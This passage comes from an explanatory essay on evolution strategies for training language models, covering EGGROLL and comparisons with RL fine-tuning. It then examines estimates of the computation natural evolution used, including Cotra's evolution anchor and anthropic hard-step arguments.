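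Each variant answers many questions before it gets a score, so a population of 30 requires many more than 30 episodes. In one of Dailey and colleagues' runs, on small Sudoku puzzles, 30 variants each attempted 800 puzzles per step for 500 steps, a total of 12 million attempts.

Even so, a population of 30 is tiny for a model with 7 billion parameters. Dailey and colleagues calculate that each step moves such a model about 15,000 times further in irrelevant directions than in the useful one. They tested whether a larger population would help by taking saved copies of the model from the Sudoku run and measuring the gain from single steps with different values of N. The gain rose with N and levelled off at around 30. Adding more variants continued to reduce the random movement, but by then that movement was doing almost no harm. The curvature formula predicts this if C is small.

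### Making each variant cheap

A population of thousands or millions raises a practical problem because every variant needs its own noise. For a single weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an ordinary ES perturbation has about 16.8 million random numbers. A GPU is fast when it can load a number once and use it in many calculations, but here it would have to load or generate 16.8 million new numbers for each variant and use each only once or a few times.

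Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, avoid this with a method called EGGROLL. For a matrix W with m rows and n columns, they draw a random list a of m numbers and a random list b of n numbers, and build the perturbation by multiplying every entry of a by every entry of b. A matrix made this way has rank one. The method can add up r such products to get rank r, but rank one usually works well. The perturbed layer then computes

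$$(W + \sigma\,a b^{\top})\,x = Wx + \sigma\,a\,(b\cdot x)$$

for an input x. The GPU loads W once and uses it for all the variants. What is specific to a variant is b·x, which is a single number, and the multiplication of a by that number.

| For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Ordinary ES | EGGROLL, rank one |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers per variant | mn ≈ 16.8 million | m + n = 8,192 |
| Extra FLOP per input for the perturbation, if calculated separately | about 34 million | about 16,000 |

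The noise takes up about 2,000 times less memory. Each variant still has to compute Wx, at about 34 million FLOP per input, so it needs at least as much computation as the unaltered model. EGGROLL comes close to that limit, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model alone. Sarkar and colleagues report that it trains over a hundred times faster than ordinary ES when models have billions of parameters and populations are large.

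The restriction to rank one applies to each perturbation but not to the update, which is a weighted average of many different rank-one matrices. With at least 4,096 variants, it can change the matrix in any direction. The restriction also adds very little noise. Kaya and Hashemi show that it raises the factor d + 1 in the error formula to

$$mn + 1 + \frac{2(m+n+1)}{r}$$

which is an increase of only 0.098% for this matrix at rank one. (They also construct a function on which rank-one perturbations push the parameters away from the best point, but it requires a score that varies sharply within the range of the perturbations.)

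The term mn remains, however. EGGROLL reduces the computation for each variant, but not the number of variants needed according to the classic objection. The same is true of most later improvements. EGGROLL tests each perturbation twice, once added and once subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi replaced the second test with a comparison against the average of the other variants. In the same training time, this raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 2.9 to 14.1 percentage points for models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The change is useful, but it cuts the number of tests only by about half.

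### A language model from random parameters

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL for a harder task, training a language model from scratch. The model was a recurrent network (one that processes text in order and updates a memory as it goes) with 6 layers of width 256, and it learned to predict text one character at a time. All its weights were 8-bit whole numbers, and its only nonlinear step was clipping results to the 8-bit range. This design would have been hard to train with backpropagation, because rounding and clipping leave no useful gradient in many places.

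The experiments used populations from 2 to 1,048,576, with the same 16 text sequences per step. With the largest population, the model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better). A Transformer (the standard design for language models) with the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size, reached 3.58. A population of 2 did much worse than the larger ones.

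This shows that ES can train a language model from random parameters, which is more than the classic objection would lead you to expect, but not that it can do so efficiently. The largest run took around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the Transformer. The comparison also favoured ES, because the Transformer was trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the optimiser developers normally use. Both losses are also poor, given that large language models get below 1 bit per byte on ordinary English text.

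The largest run also used a very large population for the size of its network. A Transformer with that width and depth has about 5 million parameters, so if the recurrent network was of similar size, the run used roughly one variant for every five parameters. The fine-tuning runs on models with 7 billion parameters used one for every 230 million. It isn't clear that the largest run needed such a large population. The first release of the experiment, on Sarkar and colleagues' project page, reported 3.41 bits per byte with a population of 262,144. If the set-ups were otherwise the same, quadrupling the population barely improved the result.

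Sarkar and colleagues also trained small policies from scratch on 16 games and control tasks. EGGROLL did better than ordinary ES on 7, about as well on 7 and worse on 2. This is good evidence that rank-one noise does not harm performance, but the policies had only three layers of 256 units, so we can infer little about large networks from these results.

### How the fine-tuning results held up

The large advantage over RL that Qiu and colleagues found for ES seems to have come partly from weak RL results. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with GRPO on two small models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. On Countdown with the Llama model of 1 billion parameters, ES solved 15.2% of problems, close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues reported. But GRPO solved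 37.6%, compared with at most 14.5% in their work. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the GRPO software, its settings or the method of evaluation may explain the difference.

They also found that ES damaged abilities the model already had. While a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown with ES, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10% from its peak. Much of this loss came after the Countdown score had stopped improving. The model trained with GRPO kept its HellaSwag score. After 500 steps, ES had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had, which fits the large random movement that Dailey and colleagues describe.

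In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that the movement causes the forgetting. They found that the largest parameter changes, a small share of the total, produced the gains on the trained task, and that most of the others had little effect. With suitable training settings, their models largely kept their other abilities. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, and Abdi and colleagues did train on only 200 examples per task. On this evidence, forgetting is a risk of ES but can probably be avoided.

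ES has an advantage over RL when a model can make several attempts at a problem. This is measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, they typically drew level at k = 2, and ES was ahead at higher k. With enough attempts, some of the original models overtook their RL-trained versions, but none overtook their ES-trained versions. RL tends to concentrate a model's answers on a few successful approaches, so the model loses correct answers it would occasionally have given before training.

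Hayes and colleagues work at Cognizant AI Lab, which also developed the 30-variant method, but Ba and colleagues found the same pattern independently. They gave ES and GRPO equal computation. GRPO improved single-attempt results more on average, while ES had the higher average at 16 and 32 attempts. In 15 of 18 comparisons, models trained with GRPO on GSM8K scored below the original model at both 16 and 32 attempts.

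*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that direct ES becomes "ineffective and unstable" in large language models, and proposes a modified method. The scores above are hard to reconcile with "ineffective", but ES can be unstable with the wrong settings.

### Dense and sparse rewards

One cause of instability is a reward that gives too few distinct scores. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) scored the model twice for each perturbation, once with it added to the weights and once with it subtracted, and used the difference between the two scores. With a dense reward, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, the scores almost always differ, so ES can learn from even one pair. If the reward is sparse, with each answer marked only right or wrong, both versions may get the same number right, and ES then learns nothing from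 the pair.

Let q be the probability of a tie. All N pairs tie with probability q^N, so a 95% chance of at least one useful pair requires

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln q}$$

Cho and Han measured q at about 0.19 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model answering 16 GSM8K questions at a time, so two pairs are enough. Across three model sizes and four batch sizes, no more than five pairs were needed.

In practice, training with two pairs still collapsed under the usual method of standardising the scores. With so few pairs, standardising turns a trivial difference into a full-sized step. When Cho and Han used the raw differences instead, training no longer collapsed, and the larger models improved. (Ba and colleagues found standardising important for success, but with 32 variants, where it is much less erratic.)

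These models could already solve between 31% and 64% of the questions. ES gets much less signal from a network that almost always fails. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, independently of the others, both versions will get all 16 questions wrong about 97% of the time, and ES needs 94 pairs for a 95% chance that at least one is useful. If the chance is one in a million, it needs about 94,000 pairs. That is only enough to get some signal at a single step, and the signal might come from a lucky guess.

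### Why fine-tuning is the easier case

A network with random parameters is in roughly this position on any hard task with a sparse reward. A pretrained model avoids it because the model already gives some correct answers, and small changes to its parameters make them more or less frequent. Dailey and colleagues found that at the start of fine-tuning, a sizeable share of random perturbations improved the model, and that perturbing it did little harm on average. ES therefore had many useful directions to find, and could move the parameters a lot at random during the search without doing much damage.

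Other results also suggest that success depends heavily on pretraining. Ba and colleagues found that larger pretrained models need smaller populations, the opposite of what the classic objection predicts. This is probably because larger models have learned more in pretraining and need less adjustment. In Cho and Han's experiments with two pairs, the 0.5-billion-parameter model improved at an easier task, classifying questions, but not at GSM8K, where it was weakest. Qiu and colleagues suggest that their small population may work because fine-tuning a language model has a low intrinsic dimension. Nobody has shown that learning language, or most of what people can do, from a random starting point has a low intrinsic dimension.

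Training from random parameters does not always require a huge population. Dailey and colleagues trained an image classifier with 60,000 parameters this way on MNIST, using only 16 variants. But MNIST is an easy task, and even a random guess is right a tenth of the time, so ES gets useful differences in score from the beginning.

A convincing test of ES would train the same large network from random parameters with ES and with the strongest alternative. For predicting text, that is backpropagation with a well-tuned optimiser, and for tasks that provide only a reward, it is a well-tuned RL method. ES would have to reach the same score with the same total FLOP, counting every variant and every run used to choose settings. It would also have to do this at larger sizes, say from 10 million parameters to a billion, because if the objection is right, ES will fall further behind as the network grows.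 The 180-fold gap in GPU-hours was measured at only one small network size, so we can't tell from it whether the gap widens.

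## How much computation did natural evolution use?

Natural evolution produced general competence, so an estimate of the computation it used can be compared with the amount computers can perform. Some researchers base their estimates on the number of animals and neurons (nerve cells) that have lived, and others on the energy in sunlight.

An estimate based on neurons multiplies three quantities:

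$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{neurons alive at one time} \times \text{FLOP/s per neuron} \times \text{seconds}$$

Neurons do not perform floating-point operations, so the middle quantity is the computing power a machine would need to imitate one neuron in real time. The power needed depends heavily on how exact the imitation has to be.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give two reasons for counting only nervous systems. First, much of evolution's work went into problems that engineers can skip. For example, computers run on electricity, so engineers don't need to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy. Second, testing the variants in an evolutionary algorithm usually takes far more computation than producing them. A brain can be tested only after it has developed, learned and acted. In ES terms, each animal is a variant and its life is an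 episode, and nearly all the computation goes into running the episodes.

### Starting from insects

Shulman and Bostrom wanted to know how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of nervous systems in one year. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time.
2. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons. If every insect had that many, there would be 10^24 insect neurons.
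3. Ten times as many, 10^25, allows for small crustaceans, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals.
4. Nervous systems have existed for somewhat less than a billion years, which they round up to a billion.
5. To fit a billion years into one, the computer must run a billion times faster than life did. At every second it must therefore do the work of 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 neurons running in real time.
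6. Multiplying 10^34 by the FLOP/s per neuron gives the required speed.

The second step is deliberately generous. Ants have about 250,000 neurons and honeybees almost a million, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Humans hardly affect the count, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, at most a ten-millionth of the total.

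For the last step, Shulman and Bostrom list neuron models that differ in detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, needs 1,200,000 FLOP/s. Dividing the cell into many compartments and simulating each one adds three to four orders of magnitude. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units could use two to three orders of magnitude less computation than the very simple model.

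The table applies each estimate of the computation needed per neuron to the 10^25 neurons. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so multiplying the computing speed in operations per second by that number gives the total operations for a year.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
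| Very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Many compartments | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom's published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The high end agrees with the most detailed model, but the low end doesn't follow from their inputs. It would require simulating each neuron with 0.001 FLOP/s, or one operation every 17 minutes. The least demanding model they describe uses 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives a total of 10^34 FLOP/s. They may have twice subtracted the three orders of magnitude for grouping neurons.

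The published range is also easy to misread because it gives the speed needed to finish in one year, while most other estimates give total operations. A ten-year run would need a machine a tenth as fast and would perform the same number of operations. With the low end corrected, the totals run from about 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP.

### Starting from worms

The figure that later writers cite most often is 10^41 FLOP. It comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra on biological anchors, which are estimates of the computing needed for general AI based on quantities in biology. This one is called the evolution anchor. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the derivation in full:

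1. Animals split off from other complex life about 600 million years ago, and nearly all animals have neurons. Cotra takes this as 10^16 seconds of evolution.
2. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive at any time. Cotra uses 10^21.
3. Each nematode performs about 10^4 FLOP/s.
4. Together they perform 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s.
5. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

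Cotra used nematodes to represent all animals, and justified this by comparing them with the people alive today. If 7 billion people each perform 10^15 FLOP/s, their total is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is close to the figure for nematodes. But for most of evolutionary history there were few people or none, while the number of animals with tiny nervous systems was probably about the same as now. Cotra concluded that the average ancestor was tiny and computed very little.

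In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt compare the computation done by all the nervous systems on Earth with the training of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which the worms would perform in about two seconds at this rate. Ahuja and Schmidt find it hard to believe that these two amounts of computing achieve comparable things.

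### Why the two totals nearly agree

Shulman and Bostrom's corrected low end, 3 × 10^41 FLOP, is only three times Cotra's figure. Both calculations use 10^25 FLOP/s for all nervous systems combined, so the whole difference comes from the length of time. Shulman and Bostrom used a billion years, which is 3.2 × 10^16 seconds, while Cotra rounded 600 million years to 10^16 seconds. Without the rounding, she would have had 1.9 × 10^16 seconds and a total of about 2 × 10^41 FLOP.

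They reach this rate from different inputs. Shulman and Bostrom's low estimate assumes 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each. Cotra assumes 10^21 nematodes at 10^4 FLOP/s each. If each worm has 302 neurons, like the best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, that makes about 3 × 10^23 neurons at about 33 FLOP/s each. Cotra's estimate thus has about 33 times fewer neurons than Shulman and Bostrom's, with about 33 times more computation per neuron.

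This makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks. The agreement holds only for the model in Shulman and Bostrom's list that needs the least computation. If each of their 10^25 neurons needs 33 FLOP/s, the total rises to 10^43 FLOP. It rises much further with the figure Cotra used for people, 10^15 FLOP/s, which is also Carlsmith's estimate in *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks. Divided among 10^11 neurons, that is 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, which brings the total for 10^25 neurons to about 3 × 10^45 FLOP.

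A worm's neuron may well warrant a lower FLOP/s estimate than a person's. A human neuron typically has thousands of synapses (connections to other neurons), while one in *C. elegans* has a few dozen. If a neuron's computation depends mainly on its number of synapses, Cotra's estimates for worms and people are roughly consistent. Insects would then fall somewhere in between, and an estimate of 1 FLOP/s per neuron would be too low for them.

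### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from Cotra's 10^41 FLOP and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10^20 nematodes, the low estimate | 10^40 |
| 10^22 nematodes, the high estimate | 10^42 |
| Add 10^24 insect neurons at 33 FLOP/s each | 4 × 10^41 |
| Cost each nematode neuron like a human one, at 10^4 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^43 |
| Start a billion years ago | 3 × 10^41 |
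| Count only the last 10 million years | 3 × 10^39 |

Uncertainty about the number of nematodes could raise or lower the total by a factor of ten. The number of insect neurons is also uncertain. It would be about 33 times smaller if the average insect had 3,000 neurons instead of 100,000.

The amount of computation assumed per neuron matters far more. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the estimates Carlsmith reviewed for the human brain run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10 to 7 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron. This spread of almost ten orders of magnitude is about the same as that between the least and most computationally demanding models in Shulman and Bostrom's list. Part of the spread reflects different aims. A biologist who wants to predict a cell's voltage needs a detailed model, but a machine that only has to behave as capably as the animal may not. The high totals in the first table are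 therefore mostly estimates of the computation needed to copy biology in detail.

The date of the first neurons has little effect on the estimate, because moving it from 600 million to a billion years ago less than doubles the time. Starting the count much later requires a reason to take all earlier evolution as given. For example, counting from ten million years ago, roughly when the line that led to humans and chimpanzees split from the gorillas, assumes that engineers begin with something like an ape's brain.

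Starting the estimate before nervous systems existed raises a different problem, because there were no neurons to count. Shulman and Bostrom mention Eric Baum's argument that some developments relevant to AI came before nervous systems, in the way the genome is organised. Today there are 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes, single cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria. If each performed 1 FLOP/s, a figure chosen only for illustration, their combined rate would be about 500,000 times that of all nervous systems in Cotra's estimate. The result therefore depends much more on what counts as computation than on the exact starting date.

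### Starting from sunlight

Ege Erdil based his estimate on how much computation the Earth's energy supply could have supported, instead of counting animals. He suggested 10^45 FLOP as a safe upper bound in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a post mainly about whether the evolution of intelligence was a lucky accident.

The method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

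$$E_{\min} = k\,T\ln 2$$

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about the temperature of the Earth's surface, the minimum energy to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year, or 4 × 10^33 in a billion years. Dividing the billion-year total by the minimum energy gives more than 10^54 erased bits, over a billion times Erdil's figure.

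The difference comes from deductions that Erdil's post mentions only briefly. His full working circulated in a document within Epoch AI, but Ahuja and Schmidt list the inputs. The calculation starts at 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, where the minimum energy to erase a bit is a hundred times lower than at 300 K. This gives 10^47 erased bits a year, from which Erdil made four deductions.

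| Deduction | Orders of magnitude removed | What remains per year |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K | 2 | 10^45 bits |
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erased bits | 2 to 3 | 10^42 to 10^43 FLOP |
| Real physical systems use far more than the minimum energy | 4 to 5 | 10^37 to 10^39 FLOP |
| Most of the energy does not go into evolution | 2 to 3 | 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP |

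Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The listed deductions would allow anything from 10^43 to 10^46. He confirmed in the comments on his post that the figure already includes about five orders of magnitude for the inefficiency of brains.

The last deduction, of three orders of magnitude, is probably too small for an estimate of nervous systems alone. Photosynthesis stores only about a thousandth of the absorbed sunlight, which already accounts for the whole deduction. Animals then eat only a fraction of what plants and algae produce, and their nervous systems use a fraction of that. So 10^45 is better read as a loose upper bound, as Erdil presented it.

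### Using the brain as the exchange rate

Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a tighter bound, so they replaced the Landauer limit with the energy a person uses per FLOP. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, estimates this in two ways, dividing either the brain's power consumption or the power a person gets from food by the brain's FLOP/s. They reason that the average joule of sunlight surely produced less computation than a joule in a human body, so either estimate should give an upper bound on evolution's total. The bounds are 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's energy and 2 × 10^40 using the whole body's, both slightly below Cotra's 10^41.

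These numbers are hard to reproduce. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s uses 2 × 10^−14 joules per FLOP. At that rate, a billion years of absorbed sunlight would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times the published bound. The gap is similar for the whole-body version. Ahuja and Schmidt must have reduced the energy by some further factor, but they describe their method as converting all the energy that the Earth absorbed. Unless that factor is justified, the results are not really upper bounds.

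The report has other problems, and its agreement with Cotra's estimate of 10^41 shouldn't carry much weight. Its table gives the upper bound from the whole-body method as 1.67 × 10^40, but its advice to readers uses 1.79 × 10^40. Its best guesses are around 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37, more than three orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt did the work in a 2023 mentorship programme, at about ten hours a week for two months. They published it as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked.

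The energy stored by photosynthesis can be used to check estimates of how much computation nervous systems did. If photosynthesis stores a thousandth of the absorbed sunlight, it has stored about 4 × 10^30 joules in a billion years. That could power 2 × 10^44 FLOP if all of it went to brains as efficient as ours. A total of 10^41 FLOP would have required one part in 2,000 of that energy, which seems possible. But 10^25 neurons running at 10^4 FLOP/s each would have required about 15 times the stored energy, unless insect neurons do far more computation per joule than human ones.

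But this check assumes that the human brain's work is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s. If the true figure is only 10^12, every total based on the brain's efficiency falls by a factor of a thousand, and if it is 7 × 10^21, every total rises by a factor of seven million. Energy limits how many neurons the Earth could have supported, but we can't use it to work out how many FLOP each neuron's work was equivalent to.

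## Does evolution's total bound what engineers would need?

Anyone with enough computing power could in principle imitate natural evolution until intelligence appeared. On this view, the total computation evolution used is an upper bound on what engineers need. They may find a method that needs less, but otherwise they can repeat evolution, which would take about 10^41 FLOP on the estimate that starts from worms. Sempere accepts that a literal rerun of evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as people, but he doubts that 10^41 FLOP would be enough to run it.

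The bound holds only if the total covers everything a rerun would compute and a rerun of that size is likely to succeed. If either condition fails, engineers could need more than 10^41 FLOP. Waste in natural selection may make the bound too loose to be of much use, but it can't make the bound false.

### The cost of a world

Sempere argues that simulating an animal's neurons also requires simulating their surroundings, because a nervous system reacts to what the animal senses. Similarly, a computer training AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computing power, but simulating a physical world may take a lot.

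If simulating the body took most of the training time for the linear walking policy of 2018, it used roughly a thousand times as much computation as calculating the actions. Each action took about as many FLOP as Cotra assigns to a nematode for one second. Applying the same ratio to evolution would raise its total to 10^44 FLOP.

Sempere's examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to the whole Earth simulated in as much detail as a weather model. Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied the speed of suitable hardware by the length of evolution and got 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 for the atmosphere. Both figures are negligible beside a total of 10^41, but both are probably far too low, because neither includes the surroundings of 10^21 worms. The Minecraft figure is for one player's computer, and weather models divide the air into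 cells that are typically kilometres wide.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied to Sempere by working out how good a world one could add without noticeably changing the estimate:

1. All nervous systems together perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Another 4 × 10^24 for the world would be a rounding error in such an uncertain estimate.
2. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre gets about 10^10 FLOP/s.
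3. A square 10 metres on a side gets about 10^12 FLOP/s, which he took to be roughly the speed of a high-end graphics card.

He thought this was probably enough to simulate the physics in detail. Simulating a smaller planet, or simulating closely only the areas with animals, would leave more computing power for each square.

The comparison with a high-end card is generous, since an RTX 4090's peak speed is nearly a hundred times higher than the speed assumed for each square. Using a card of that speed for every square would raise the total to about 4 × 10^42 FLOP, a modest change. The number of animals sharing each square is a bigger problem. Spread evenly over the Earth, 10^21 nematodes come to 200 million per square, which leaves about 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings. Kokotajlo calculated that giving every worm its own card, even a weak one of 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise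 the total by about seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP.

He didn't think the worms mattered much, and preferred to allow one card for each human-sized creature. But worms account for nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP. Their neurons belong in the total only if worms were relevant to the evolution of intelligence, and in that case the total should include their surroundings too.

Sempere was not fully convinced by the division into squares, because animals and objects cross the boundaries, and a world simulated in detail only in some places may not stay consistent. Simulators may also improve more slowly than learning algorithms, in which case simulating the world would take a growing share of the computing power.

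At the other extreme, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* counts molecules, because evolution changes DNA. It multiplies 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, by a million for other life and the environment, and by 10^16 seconds. At 1 FLOP per atom per second, the total is 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of a million is unexplained and that 1 FLOP is almost certainly too low, because atoms interact.

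Shulman and Bostrom think a close copy of nature is unlikely to be the best environment for evolving intelligence. They expect an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning and problem solving to be more efficient. They also considered putting the evolving minds into robots, which would avoid the need to simulate the physical world. But robots can't run faster than real time, so important parts of evolution might take millions of years to repeat.

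Nobody knows how simple the simulated world could be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could still produce intelligence, and gave up. A smaller planet has fewer habitats and organisms, and so fewer mutations. Coarser physics might change the climate in ways that matter. They also realised that a simplified world is a guess about what evolution needed, while the appeal of the evolution anchor is that it describes something that worked. Each simplification reduces the computing power a rerun would need, but weakens the evidence that it would succeed.

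### Whether the Earth was lucky

A rerun might also fail if the evolution of intelligence on Earth was a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. In either universe, anyone who asks how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that intelligence evolved here doesn't show that it evolves often. If it is rare, engineers might have to simulate a huge number of planets before one of them produced intelligence.

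Philosophers disagree about how much you can infer from your own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand, each in a numbered room, and you are one of them.

- Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist. Before you know your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads and only 1% are after tails.
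- The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is itself evidence for more observers. Tails therefore starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms makes them equal again.

If we apply the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to all evolved civilisations, our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, since every civilisation finds itself on a planet where intelligence evolved. The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy rather than hard to evolve by up to 10^1000, because easy evolution would produce that many times more observers like us. This would outweigh almost any evidence from biology.

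Many people would find that too strong a conclusion to draw from almost no evidence. SIA has other strange results. For example, anyone who gives any positive probability to an infinite number of observers like themselves must become certain of it. Even accepting SIA doesn't fully establish the bound. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that SIA still allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, because a few advanced civilisations could fill the available space with simulated observers.

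Under SSA, biology provides more evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors evolved whatever human intelligence requires, but it doesn't guarantee that octopuses would become clever. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, are clever too. This convergent evolution, in which the same ability evolves separately in several lineages, suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal does not take extraordinary luck.

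Shulman's slides on the question list three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are nervous systems. There may be a hard step between the abilities of crows or chimpanzees and ours. Or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend. Eyes show that repeated evolution can depend on an inherited trait, because they evolved in many lineages but all use opsins, proteins that the common ancestor already had. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, but this is weak evidence that it is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so.

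On the figures that Shulman and Bostrom use, intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, which can support life for about 5.5 billion. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, argued that we have no reason to expect the typical time for intelligence to evolve to be close to the time a planet stays habitable. If the typical time were much shorter, we should have appeared early. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that most Earth-like planets never produce intelligence.

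The economist Robin Hanson added an argument about how many lucky steps there could have been. Suppose people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among the people who succeed, the three hardest locks take about the same time to open on average, and the time left at the end of the hour is similar too. A lock that normally takes a million years would also take them about that long. So we can't tell how hard a step was from how long it took, but a lot of time left over suggests that there were few hard steps.

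In this model, a hard step is one that would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable life. The chance of completing n of them, one after another, by time t grows in proportion to t^n. Among planets that succeed at some point in a habitable period T, the fraction that succeed by time t is therefore

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

If the Earth has 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, 80% of the time has passed (t/T = 0.8). With seven hard steps, 21% of the planets that complete them all in time would have finished this early, the same figure as Hanson's. With a hundred steps, the share falls to about 2 in 10 billion. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

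In the discussion of *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil used this model to adjust the evolution anchor. He started with an estimate from Hanson's work that life had about a 10^−20 chance of producing an expanding civilisation on a given planet in ten billion years. With N hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^N, so evolution on one planet would need about 10^(20/N) times as long to reach roughly even odds.

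| Hard steps | Time needed, compared with one ordinary run | Evolution anchor after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 FLOP |
| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 FLOP |
| 3 | 5 million times | 5 × 10^47 FLOP |
| 6 | 2,000 times | 2 × 10^44 FLOP |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 FLOP |

With more than one hard step, the correction is far smaller than 10^20, because one long run is much more useful than many short ones. A long run keeps the steps it has completed, while every new planet starts from nothing. Ahuja and Schmidt give the correction as up to six orders of magnitude. They report Hanson's estimate as about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Six orders is close to the result for three steps, the low end of that range.

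The correction could be too small or too large. It could be too small because it relies on Hanson's estimate of how rare civilisations are, and Erdil worried that in an infinite universe there is no limit to how rare they could be. It could be too large because some of the hard steps may have come before nervous systems, such as the origin of life, and engineers don't have to repeat those. Erdil also suggested that no correction is needed if everything that matters for general intelligence appeared in the last ten million years or so, since hard steps should take hundreds of millions of years. That depends on a strong assumption about what matters, and Shulman and Bostrom's more cautious reading still allows one hard step in that time.

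Evolution could also have been unlucky. In the discussion of Erdil's question, one commenter guessed there was a 10% chance that the anchor should be ten times higher and the same chance that it should be ten times lower. Someone pointed out in reply that we see no sign of other civilisations, which is easier to explain if evolution on Earth was lucky at some point.

### How much of the search was waste

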